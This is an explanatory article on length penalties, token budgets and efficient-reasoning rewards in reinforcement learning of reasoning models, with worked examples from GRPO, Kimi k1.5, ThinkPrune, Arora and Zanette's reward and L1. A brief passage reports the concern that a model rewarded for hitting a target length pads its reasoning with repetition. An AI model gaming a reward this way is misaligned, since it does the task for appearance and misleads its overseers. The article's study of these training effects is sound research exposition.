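# Length penalties and efficient-reasoning objectives in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

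## What is a reasoning model, and why does its reasoning grow long?

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Like any language model, it writes text one token at a time, and a token is roughly a short word or part of one. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made such models familiar in 2024 and 2025, and according to *Exstill* (2026), every frontier model now reasons. A chain of thought can run from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands. Each token adds computation and waiting time, and OpenAI bills customers for reasoning tokens as output.

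Developers therefore try to shorten the chains of reasoning. They penalize the model for using more tokens during training, train it to keep to a stated token budget, or cut the reasoning off while the model is writing it. All of these methods counter a tendency toward long reasoning that comes from how the models learn.

### Training on the final answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of R1-Zero, an early version of the model. The developers started with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked examples. A fixed prompt told the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The model then attempted problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and a program graded the results, comparing final answers in mathematics with the known ones and running code against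 test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, covered the format, and neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained.

This is reinforcement learning. The model samples attempts, a reward scores them, and an update to its weights makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. During training, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response also grew steadily longer, although the reward had no term for length.

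The update needs a standard by which to call a rollout good. DeepSeek-AI used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes that standard from the other rollouts for the same question. The advantage of rollout *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

If two of four rollouts are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified account in which the update raises the likelihood of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the likelihood of those with a negative one. If only one of the four were correct, its advantage would be +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each, so a rare success is reinforced more strongly than a common one. If all four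 were correct, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a needless restatement in a correct rollout gets the same +1 as the step that solved the problem. Sound reasoning in the first half of a wrong rollout likewise gets the same −1 as the mistake that led to the wrong answer.

### Why a reward for the answer leaves length free

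A correct answer earns a reward of 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000. Suppose a model solves 60% of some class of problems, and a 300-token check at the end raises that to 61%. Rollouts with the check then have an average advantage about 0.02 higher than those without it (0.01 divided by a standard deviation of 0.49). That difference is too small to stand out from the noise in any one group of 16 rollouts, but its effect accumulates over many thousands of groups. Because the reward doesn't penalize the extra tokens, the model learns to include the check.

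By the same arithmetic, training favors a second check, or trying a second method after the first has worked, as long as the extra text helps more often than it hurts. Training also does nothing to discourage habits that contribute nothing. If each token reduced the reward by even one ten-thousandth of the reward for a correct answer, the 300-token check would lose 0.03 to gain 0.01, and training would discourage it.

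The only hard limit on length in R1-Zero's training was the maximum response size, which DeepSeek-AI raised from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point, so the old limit had probably restricted both.

DeepSeek-AI also reported that the longer responses included reflection on earlier steps, attempts at alternative solutions and, at one stage, a sudden rise in the word "wait". It presented this behavior as emerging from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero started, and found a fair number of self-reflections before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but its reflections were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning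 increased a behavior the base model already had.

### A second source of length: averaging the loss

Part of the growth may be an unintended effect of how the training update accounts for length. The version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analyzed divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the number of tokens in that rollout. Suppose that, of the four rollouts above, one correct and one wrong rollout have 500 tokens each, and the other correct and wrong rollouts have 2,000 each. Each token then carries a weight of +0.002 in the short correct rollout, +0.0005 in the long correct one, −0.002 in the short wrong one, and −0.0005 in the long wrong one. Training thus favors shorter correct answers but penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers, so a model that is failing on a problem drifts toward longer wrong answers.

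Two other papers support this account. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) infers that training only on correct samples should favor short responses, while training only on wrong samples should encourage long ones. Consistent with this, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler training method led to longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used only correct ones.

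Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. They named the result Dr. GRPO and compared it with ordinary GRPO on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO limited that growth and substantially shortened the wrong answers on the evaluation benchmarks. Length still rose along with reward under Dr. GRPO, as one would expect if extra reasoning sometimes helps the model answer correctly and is never penalized.

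Liu and colleagues found the same flaw, division by response length, in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, the older algorithm from which GRPO derives. But DeepSeek-AI writes its own objective over whole responses, without that division, so the formula alone doesn't show how much of the growth in R1-Zero's responses came from this bias.

### Overthinking

Overthinking means spending tokens that do not improve the answer. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the best-known example. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, for the sum of 2 and 3. The model stated the correct answer within 39 tokens, then produced twelve more solutions, using 901 tokens in all. It broke the sum into smaller steps, counted objects, subtracted to check, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and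 considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result. Several of the thirteen solutions repeated earlier ones, and when the researchers used GPT-4o to group them by strategy, it found seven distinct strategies.

Chen and colleagues then measured the pattern in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics problems, from elementary-school arithmetic to high-school competitions. They used another model to split each response into solutions, where a solution is any stretch of text that states an answer. Most responses contained two to four solutions. In more than 92% of the responses that contained the correct answer, the first solution already had it, and that first solution generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. The models produced more solutions for easy problems than for hard ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 4.6 on the two lowest levels of the competition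 set and 3.9 on the two highest. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, and the third tended to try a new approach.

Researchers calculated the 92% figure by checking solutions against known answers, which a model doesn't have while it is solving a problem. In the remaining cases, a later solution was the first correct one. The figure also doesn't settle whether longer reasoning is worth the extra computation on harder problems.

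These were early models, and their successors differ widely. In *OptimalThinkingBench*, Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 33 models on questions such as the length in centimeters of a one-meter rod. They kept a general-knowledge question only if a model without a chain of thought had answered it correctly in all eight attempts, so reasoning could do little to improve accuracy.

| Model | Thinking tokens per easy question | Accuracy |
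|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1,632 | 98.3% |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7% |

The most verbose model in the table used about twenty times as many tokens as the most concise one and got slightly fewer questions right. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 97.4% with its reasoning switched off.

Open models still produce surplus reasoning on harder material. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five open models wrote 41 to 52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding procedure, in which they cut each chain of thought at successive points, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and located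 the earliest point at which accuracy peaked. On average, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after that point, ranging from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

Guan and colleagues also found that accuracy at the end of the chain was 9 percentage points below the peak. That figure probably overstates the harm, because the highest of many noisy estimates tends to exceed the true value. The 64.3% is an average over chains that vary widely. Two attempts by the same model at the same question differed by 20 percentage points in their surplus.

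Both 2026 studies used models of at most about 32 billion parameters, some of them from early 2025. The evidence is less direct for the larger commercial systems, whose developers now offer reasoning length as a setting. *Exstill* cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the best score of the earlier Sonnet 4.5 on a software-engineering benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. It also reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort setting from 25 to 100 increases its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks by nine points and uses about two and a half times as many tokens. So the newer systems can be much terser than QwQ-32B-Preview was, and at least some of the extra tokens at high effort improve results.

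### What the extra tokens contain

A token count does not distinguish useful checks from needless repetition. Five terms describe most of what a long chain of thought contains beyond the direct route to an answer. The sample lines are invented examples of reasoning about 17 × 24.

| Behavior | Meaning | Sample line |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Trying alternative approaches or hypotheses | "Suppose I use 25 − 1 in place of 24." |
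| Verification | Checking a result already reached | "408 divided by 24 is 17, so the product is right." |
| Backtracking | Abandoning a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point | "Wait, I split 24 into 20 and 6. Back to the split." |
| Repetition | Restating or recomputing what the chain already contains | "So 17 × 24 is 408. As I found, 17 × 24 is 408." |
| Digression | Reasoning that does not bear on the task | "A regular polygon with 17 sides has a famous construction." |

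Researchers usually count these behaviors by their wording. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden et al., 2025) treats "what if" and "let's try" as signs of exploration, "check" and "confirm" as signs of verification, and "wait" and "actually" as signs of backtracking. It identifies repetition by looking for recurring calculations, questions, or phrases of five or more words. Digression is not among its categories, and it has no typical vocabulary that a keyword search could find.

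Such counts are rough because the same word can be interpreted in different ways. Xiang and colleagues treat "wait" as a mark of verification or self-correction in one analysis and of backtracking in another. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists both "wait" and "alternatively" as signs that the model is reconsidering earlier text, while *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) treats "alternatively" as a switch to a new approach. The latter paper also finds that early reasoning models switched approaches more often on harder problems and in incorrect responses. Harder problems can lead to both more switching and more errors, so this finding does not show that switching causes errors.

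A token penalty applies to all five behaviors at the same rate, regardless of how much each contributes to the answer. Experiments can measure which of them become rarer under such a penalty. A further question is whether any of them resembles side acquisition, which means gaining a resource, permission or option that the present task does not need and that stays usable afterwards. Another is whether a token penalty would also discourage side acquisition.

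## How does a length penalty enter the reward?

A length penalty changes only the score that each rollout receives. Designs differ in which rollouts they penalize and in what they compare a rollout's length with. Those choices determine how strongly the penalty favors short answers on easy and hard questions. A single group of four rollouts is enough to compare the designs. Three are correct and have 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the fourth is wrong and has 3,000 tokens.

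### A charge on every token

The simplest design subtracts an amount proportional to length:

R = correct − λL

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, L is the number of tokens in the response, and λ is the reward lost per token, as a fraction of the reward for a correct answer. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses this form with λ = α/L_max, where L_max is the maximum response length and α is the penalty for a response of that length. The paper recommends a small α so that the penalty does not interfere too much with the accuracy reward. With λ = 0.00005, or 0.05 per thousand tokens, the four rollouts receive rewards of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and −0.15.

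The length penalty also applies to incorrect rollouts, which matters most on questions the model cannot yet solve. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, the group produces no update without a penalty. With the penalty, the shortest failure gets the highest reward, so training pushes the model to fail sooner. This saves tokens but makes long attempts rarer, and one of those might eventually have reached a solution.

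Zhu and Li's 2025 survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, lists a reward by Su and Cardie that applies a linear length penalty to every response but adjusts the penalty per token during training according to the model's accuracy.

### Charging correct answers only

A correctness-gated penalty exempts wrong answers. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, write the linear version as:

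R = 1 − λL if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise

The four rollouts now receive rewards of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0. A group of 16 failures again produces no update, so the model no longer learns to give up early. But wrong answers now get shorter only to the extent that habits learned on correct answers carry over to them. This is likely, because whether an answer will be correct isn't known while the model is writing it.

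A linear length penalty can lower the reward without limit. At a penalty of 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens receives −0.2, which is less than a wrong answer receives, so training would favor wrong answers over long correct ones. A developer can avoid this by setting the penalty low enough for the longest answer worth having, or by choosing a bounded formula. Zhu and Li list one by Ling and colleagues that gives a correct answer 1 + α/L^γ, where L is the response length. The bonus shrinks as the response grows, but the total never falls below 1, and an extra thousand tokens reduces the reward much less at 10,000 tokens than at 1,000.

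Other designs narrow the charge further. In Song and Zheng's version, also in the survey, length affects the reward only when every rollout in the group is correct. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) takes the median length of the correct rollouts as a target and charges only for the excess:

P = λ(L − L_target)/L_target

In this formula, λ is the penalty for a rollout twice the target length. With λ = 0.1 and the median of 2,000 tokens, the correct 3,000-token rollout receives a penalty of 0.05 and the two shorter ones receive none. The method then divides the penalty among the reasoning steps, with more of it on the steps that contribute least. Ordinary GRPO instead gives every token of a rollout the same advantage.

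### Kimi k1.5: length relative to the other attempts

Kimi k1.5 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its developers, Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, place each rollout on a scale between the shortest and the longest in its group:

s = 0.5 − (L − L_shortest)/(L_longest − L_shortest)

The shortest rollout gets s = 0.5 and the longest gets −0.5. A correct rollout receives s as its length reward. A wrong one receives s if s is negative and 0 otherwise, so it can be penalized for being long but not rewarded for being short. The developers multiply this length reward by a weight and add it to the correctness reward. With an illustrative weight of 0.1, the four rollouts receive total rewards of 1.05, 1.00, 0.95 and −0.05.

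The penalty per token depends on the range of lengths in the group. In the example, the range is 2,000 tokens, so each extra token lowers the reward by 0.1/2,000, or 0.00005. If the rollouts had 2,000, 2,010, 2,020 and 2,020 tokens, their rewards would be the same as in the example, but each extra token would lower the reward by 0.005, a hundred times as much. The difference in reward between the shortest and longest attempts at a question is therefore the same whether they differ by a sentence or by several pages.

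The Kimi Team found that the length penalty could slow learning early in training, so they trained without it at first and then applied it at a constant strength. To produce a separate short-reasoning model, they added a second phase with the penalty and a much lower maximum response length. The resulting model solved 60.8% of AIME 2024 problems with an average of 3,272 tokens, while the full model solved 77.5%. Because the second phase changed two things at once, the lower accuracy can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

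### A hard cutoff

The last main form sets a token limit instead of penalizing each token. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) discards everything after a fixed number of tokens and grades what remains. The training prompt includes the limit. A rollout earns 1 if a correct answer appears before the limit and 0 otherwise. With a limit of 2,500 tokens, the four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0. The correct 3,000-token rollout scores the same as a wrong one, and the 1,000-token rollout has no advantage over the 2,000-token one.

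If the limit is far below the model's usual length, almost every rollout scores 0, which leaves little signal to train on. Hou and colleagues therefore lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then to 2,000. Before each new stage, they tested saved versions of the model on the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems. Among the versions that kept at least 90% of the original accuracy, they continued from the one with the shortest responses. They trained on 2,470 problems from past AIME and AMC competitions, with 16 rollouts per problem.

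They tested three models on four sets of mathematics problems. The figures are averages over the four sets.

| Model | Before training | 2,000-token limit at once | Limit lowered in three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 tokens | 56.9%, 4,650 tokens | 57.4%, 3,574 tokens |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 tokens | 61.7%, 3,429 tokens | 63.2%, 3,370 tokens |
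| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 tokens | 82.7%, 4,824 tokens | 82.4%, 4,494 tokens |

The model in the first row shortened its reasoning by two thirds without losing accuracy, probably because a gain from the extra training offset a loss from the cutoff. It had learned to reason only by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and Hou and colleagues note that further reinforcement learning tends to improve such models. The other two models, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 and 3.2 percentage points. Lowering the limit in stages helped both small models but not QwQ-32B, whose accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped sharply once its reasoning became shorter than a certain length.

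The models could write up to 32,768 tokens in these tests, and they often exceeded their training limit. The first model in the table, trained in stages to a 2,000-token limit, still averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME 2024. Hou and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can still reason at length on difficult problems. The reward formula may also contribute, because when all 16 rollouts for a question overrun the limit, they all score 0 and produce no update. The cutoff therefore does little to directly shorten responses to the questions that need the most reasoning.

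DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Zhu and Li include in their survey, softens the cutoff with a penalty that starts some distance before the limit and grows steadily to a full point at the limit. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) makes the cutoff harsher by giving a score of −1 to any response that overruns the limit. This is less than a wrong answer gets, so a model that is running out of room does better to guess than to continue.

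### Arora and Zanette's reward

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, combine a correctness gate with a comparison within the group, and they bound the charge. Their reward is:

R = correct × (1 − α·σ(z)), where z = (L − mean)/std

The mean and standard deviation are computed over the correct rollouts for the same prompt, so z measures how unusually long a response is for that prompt. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts z into a number between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 for a response of average length and approaches 1 for a very long one. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets the upper limit of the penalty. A correct answer of any length therefore receives a reward above 1 − α, which is more than a wrong answer receives.

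Among the same four rollouts, the correct ones have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of about 816, which gives z-values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The sigmoid turns these into 0.23, 0.50 and 0.77. With α = 0.2, the correct rollouts get rewards of about 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the wrong one gets 0.

Arora and Zanette compute a leave-one-out advantage, which is a rollout's reward minus the average reward of the others in its group. For the shortest rollout, the other rewards (0.90, 0.85 and 0) average 0.58, so its advantage is about +0.37. The last column of the table shows the advantages when the wrong rollout is excluded.

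| Rollout | Reward | Advantage, one of four wrong | Advantage, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 0.95 | +0.37 | +0.08 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.90 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.85 | +0.23 | −0.08 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.90 | |

Training reinforces all three correct rollouts, including the longest, when the fourth attempt fails, but discourages the longest when all four succeed. The gap between the shortest and longest correct rollouts hardly changes (from about 0.15 to 0.16), but correctness no longer contributes to the advantages, so length alone determines which rollouts become more likely. As a model improves, more of its groups contain only correct rollouts, and a growing share of training optimizes only for brevity.

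Arora and Zanette omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the all-correct group are small. Dividing would have enlarged them to the same size for any α.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation also makes the penalty per token smaller on questions where the model's correct attempts vary widely in length. Near the average length, each extra token lowers the reward by α/4 divided by the standard deviation. In the example that is about 0.00006, so a 300-token check lowers the reward by 0.018. On a harder question with ten times the spread, the same check would lower it by 0.0018. If training makes the model's responses more uniform in length, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty per token grows. The penalty applies at every length.

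*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) adopts the same reward but strengthens the penalty, raising α to as high as 1.0, where an unusually long correct answer receives barely more reward than a wrong one.

### Why the ideal optimum keeps full accuracy

Arora and Zanette also argue theoretically that the penalty need not reduce accuracy. In the simplified setting of their Proposition 4.3, the model with the highest possible expected reward under the penalty answers every training question correctly, as the best model without a penalty would.

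To prove this, suppose the best model gave some wrong response a probability of 10%. The wrong response earns 0, while every correct response earns more than 1 − α, which is above zero. Moving the 10% to a correct response would raise the expected reward, so it could not have been the best model. The same reasoning works for any α below 1.

The proposition assumes "tabular representation" and "coverage". Tabular representation means that the model chooses from a fixed list of complete responses for a prompt and can set their probabilities to any values, independently for each prompt. Coverage means that the list for every prompt contains at least one correct response.

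A tabular model doesn't need a chain of thought, because it can assign any probability to any response and so can put all of it on the shortest correct one, which for a competition problem may be just the number. A real model usually has to work the number out, and it is less likely to find it when it writes less. It also uses the same weights for every question, so an update that shortens its reasoning on an easy question can also shorten it on a hard one.

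Coverage holds in theory for any question that has an answer, but training learns only from responses the model samples, and Arora and Zanette sample eight per question. If all eight are wrong, every reward is 0, even though a correct response exists. Training also stops long before any optimum, in their case after 100 steps.

The proposition therefore rules out a conflict between brevity and correctness in the reward itself, because a long correct answer cannot score below a wrong one. It does not predict how accuracy will change during training, which has to be tested experimentally.

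### What the penalty cost in practice

Arora and Zanette trained two small models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen models to imitate R1. Each run used about 3,200 mathematics problems and took around 20 hours. The table gives their results for the larger, 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school (GSM8K), harder (MATH500) and competition (AIME 2024) problems.

| Setting | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
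|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 92.6%, 1,626 tokens | 93.3%, 4,044 tokens | 55.7%, 13,173 tokens |
| α = 0 | 93.6%, 1,346 tokens | 92.7%, 3,340 tokens | 53.7%, 11,725 tokens |
| α = 0.05 | 92.7%, 943 tokens | 92.3%, 3,259 tokens | 56.0%, 10,768 tokens |
| α = 0.1 | 91.7%, 813 tokens | 92.1%, 2,824 tokens | 51.3%, 10,893 tokens |
| α = 0.2 | 88.9%, 249 tokens | 88.3%, 1,978 tokens | 53.3%, 9,209 tokens |
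| α = 0.4 | 82.3%, 106 tokens | 83.3%, 1,719 tokens | 51.3%, 9,832 tokens |

At α = 0.1, the model used 30% fewer tokens on MATH500 and lost about one percentage point of accuracy. Reinforcement learning without the penalty (α = 0) alone shortened responses by 17%. Arora and Zanette suggest this may be because the model had never gone through reinforcement learning before or because the training problems were too easy. Compared with that run, the model trained with the penalty used 15% fewer tokens and was 0.6 percentage points less accurate.

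At α = 0.2, the model used 30% fewer tokens on AIME 2024 and lost 2.4 points of accuracy. The test has only 30 problems, each attempted ten times, so the loss amounts to seven successes in 300 attempts. Accuracy on this test also doesn't fall steadily as α rises, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. The loss at α = 0.2 is clearer on the larger test sets, where accuracy fell by five points on MATH500 and nearly four on GSM8K.

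At α = 0.2, response length fell by 85% on GSM8K, 51% on MATH500 and 30% on AIME 2024. This pattern is expected if the pressure to shorten responses is strongest on problems where every attempt succeeds. At α = 0.4, MATH500 accuracy fell by ten points, although Proposition 4.3 also covers that setting. Arora and Zanette suggest that the responses probably shortened too quickly for the model to adapt.

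The paper also compares the method with simpler ways of saving tokens. When cut off at 8,000 tokens, the original 7B model averaged 3,321 tokens on MATH500 and scored 88.6%, so the model trained at α = 0.1 gave shorter responses and was more accurate. Training the model to imitate its own shortest correct solutions reduced the average to 1,430 tokens, but accuracy fell to 78.2%.

In one example, they asked the 7B model for the sum of 1 and 1. Before training, it wrote more than a page, much as QwQ-32B-Preview did for 2 + 3. After training with a strong penalty (α = 0.4), it identified the two numbers, added them and stopped.

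### When does a habit survive the charge?

The penalty on a habit such as checking the answer has to be weighed against the correct answers the habit adds. For the linear penalty on correct answers, the following rule gives the point at which the two balance. It is calculated from the reward formula and is not a published result.

Suppose that without the habit the model succeeds with probability p and writes L tokens. The habit adds c tokens and raises the probability of success by Δp. The expected reward is p(1 − λL) without the habit and (p + Δp)(1 − λ(L + c)) with it. The second amount is larger when:

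Δp > pλc / (1 − λ(L + c))

This holds as long as λ(L + c) is below 1, so that a correct answer still receives a positive reward. The numerator is the extra length penalty on answers that would have been correct anyway. The denominator is the reward for each newly correct answer minus its length penalty.

The 300-token check in the earlier example raises the success rate from 60% to 61%. If the response also contains 2,000 tokens of other reasoning and the penalty is 0.00005 per token, the numerator is 0.6 × 0.00005 × 300 = 0.009 and the denominator is 1 − 0.00005 × 2,300 = 0.885. The check would have to add 1.02 percentage points for training to keep it, but it adds only 1.00, so training would slowly remove it. With half the penalty per token, it would need to add only 0.48 points, and training would reinforce it.

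When the penalty applies to every answer, right or wrong, the rule is Δp > λc. The two designs treat hard questions very differently, as the same 300-token check shows.

| Success rate without the check | Gain needed if only correct answers pay | Gain needed if every answer pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.17 points | 1.5 points |
| 60% | 1.02 points | 1.5 points |
| 95% | 1.61 points | 1.5 points |
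| 99% | 1.68 points | 1.5 points |

With the correctness gate, the check adds little to the expected penalty on a question that the model rarely solves, because only correct answers are penalized for length. On a question that the model solves 99% of the time, training removes the check under either design, because even a perfect check could raise accuracy by only one percentage point.

With a hard cutoff, extra tokens don't reduce the reward until they push a rollout past the limit, so training keeps the model's habit of checking its answer if checking corrects more answers than it causes to overrun.

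These rules assume that the model either always or never shows the habit on questions of a given kind. They show whether training encourages or discourages the habit, but not how quickly, and the change is slow when the habit is close to the threshold. They also count only benefits that appear in the graded answer. A check that finds a flaw in the argument but leaves the final number unchanged has a Δp of zero, so any positive per-token penalty discourages it.

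Peng and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview with a linear length penalty on correct answers and, separately, with a cutoff, ThinkPrune's 4,000-token limit. Before this training, the model averaged 1,700 tokens on GSM8K and solved 86.9% of the problems. The linear penalty reduced the average to 224 tokens and accuracy to 77.2%. With the cutoff, the model averaged 1,433 tokens and solved 87.1%. Most responses to these easy problems were presumably already under 4,000 tokens, so the cutoff had little effect on them, while the linear penalty still gave the shorter of any two correct answers a higher reward.

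On AIME 2025 competition problems, the model started at 31.1% accuracy and 8,301 tokens. Training with the linear penalty lowered these to 27.5% and 6,437, while training with the cutoff lowered them to 30.8% and 7,044. Peng and colleagues report only one strength of linear penalty, and a weaker one might have reduced accuracy less. They also used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every rollout is correct, this division can make even a weak penalty act like a strong one.

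## How is a model held to a stated token budget?

The penalties described so far shorten responses but don't hold them to a particular length. A user may want to set a budget, such as 500 tokens for a quick answer or 4,000 for a careful one.

Stating a token budget in the prompt has little effect on a model that hasn't been trained to follow one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a test in which two Qwen3 models overshot tight budgets and undershot loose ones. A request for 256 tokens produced 433. Accuracy hardly changed with the requested budget.

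In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to count tokens, but it could not do so reliably. They also tried limiting the number of reasoning steps, at roughly 100 tokens per step. The model wrote longer steps when it had fewer of them, so the total length stayed about the same.

There are two main methods. One uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for keeping to the token budget in its prompt. The other leaves the model unchanged and uses software to stop or prolong its reasoning.

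### LCPO: rewarding a match with the target

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, introduced length controlled policy optimization (LCPO). For each training question, they drew a target between 100 and 4,000 tokens, with every value equally likely, and appended an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens." The model then produced a group of rollouts, and GRPO updated its weights as usual. In the first version, L1-Exact, the reward is:

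R = correct − α·|n − L|

Here n is the target length, L is the response length, and α is 0.0003. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short earns 0.7. One that misses the target by about 3,333 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong answer of exactly the requested length, and one that misses by more earns less than that wrong answer.

Misses that large are possible only when the requested length is near either end of the range, because training responses had to fit within about 4,000 tokens. Suppose the requested length is 3,900 tokens and the model correctly adds 2 and 3 in 100 tokens. It earns −0.14, less than it would for a wrong answer of 3,900 tokens.

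L1-Exact therefore penalizes answers that are shorter than the target as well as those that are longer. Each extra token raises the reward by 0.0003 below the target and lowers it by 0.0003 above. In the previous section's group of four rollouts, the correct answers had 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the wrong one had 3,000. With a target of 3,000, their rewards are 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 0. The average is 0.525, so the correct 1,000-token answer has a negative advantage and training makes it less likely.

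The reward also gives the model a strong incentive to use the number in the prompt. A model that ignored the number could minimize its average length penalty by always writing 2,050 tokens, the middle of the range, but it would still miss the target by 975 tokens on average and lose 0.29 reward per response. Because the length term also applies to wrong answers, the model can still learn to match the target from a group in which every answer is wrong.

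The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that predicts shoppers' next searches on their phones, warns that a model rewarded for approaching a prescribed length can fill the budget with repetition instead of useful reasoning. The warning is based on the form of the reward, since none of the six reward designs in the report's experiments uses an exact target. But it follows directly from L1-Exact's formula. When a response is too short, adding 300 tokens of repetition earns as much as adding a 300-token check, provided neither changes the answer.

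### L1-Max: a soft maximum

Aggarwal and Welleck then trained L1-Exact further to treat the number as a maximum. The reward for this version, L1-Max, is:

R = correct × clip(α·(n − L) + 0.5, 0, 1)

The clip function limits the value to between 0 and 1. With the offset of 0.5, a correct answer that uses exactly its budget earns 0.5, and one that slightly overruns it still earns more than a wrong answer, which always earns 0. Aggarwal and Welleck chose a gradual penalty over a hard cutoff so that GRPO would still have differences in reward to learn from. They kept the first formula for prompts that asked for an exact length.

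The table applies both rewards to the same four rollouts. For illustration, it uses α = 0.0003 throughout.

| Rollout | Exact, target 1,000 | Exact, target 3,000 | Max, budget 1,000 | Max, budget 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

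Despite its name, L1-Max also discourages long responses that stay within the budget. In the last column, the correct 3,000-token response stays within its budget but earns only 0.5, below the average reward of 0.575, so training makes it less likely. At this α, shortening a correct response keeps raising its reward until it is about 1,667 tokens under budget. With a budget of 1,000, no response can be that far under, so the reward falls from the first token.

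### How well L1 kept to its budgets

Both versions started from DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, the 1.5-billion-parameter model from the previous section. Aggarwal and Welleck trained it for 700 steps to produce L1-Exact, and for another 120 steps to produce L1-Max, on the same 40,000 mathematics problems used in its earlier reinforcement learning. They tested targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens.

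The headline error, about 3% on mathematics, compares the average response length with the target, so responses that are too long and too short cancel out. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, is 18%. A model asked for 1,000 tokens might typically miss by nearly 200, though its average over many questions would be within about 30. The table also shows the effect of 500 more training steps.

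| Test questions | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Mean error, 500 more steps | Root-mean-square error, 500 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.0% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 10.0% |
| General reasoning | 21.2% | 31.4% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| General knowledge | 40.5% | 42.6% | 23.6% | 33.5% |

L1 was trained only on mathematics, and its length control only partly carried over to other subjects. On general-knowledge questions, the largest length errors came at the highest budgets. Aggarwal and Welleck suggest that long reasoning is of little use there, so the model probably stopped early rather than padding its responses to the requested length. The additional training improved control but slightly lowered accuracy at long lengths.

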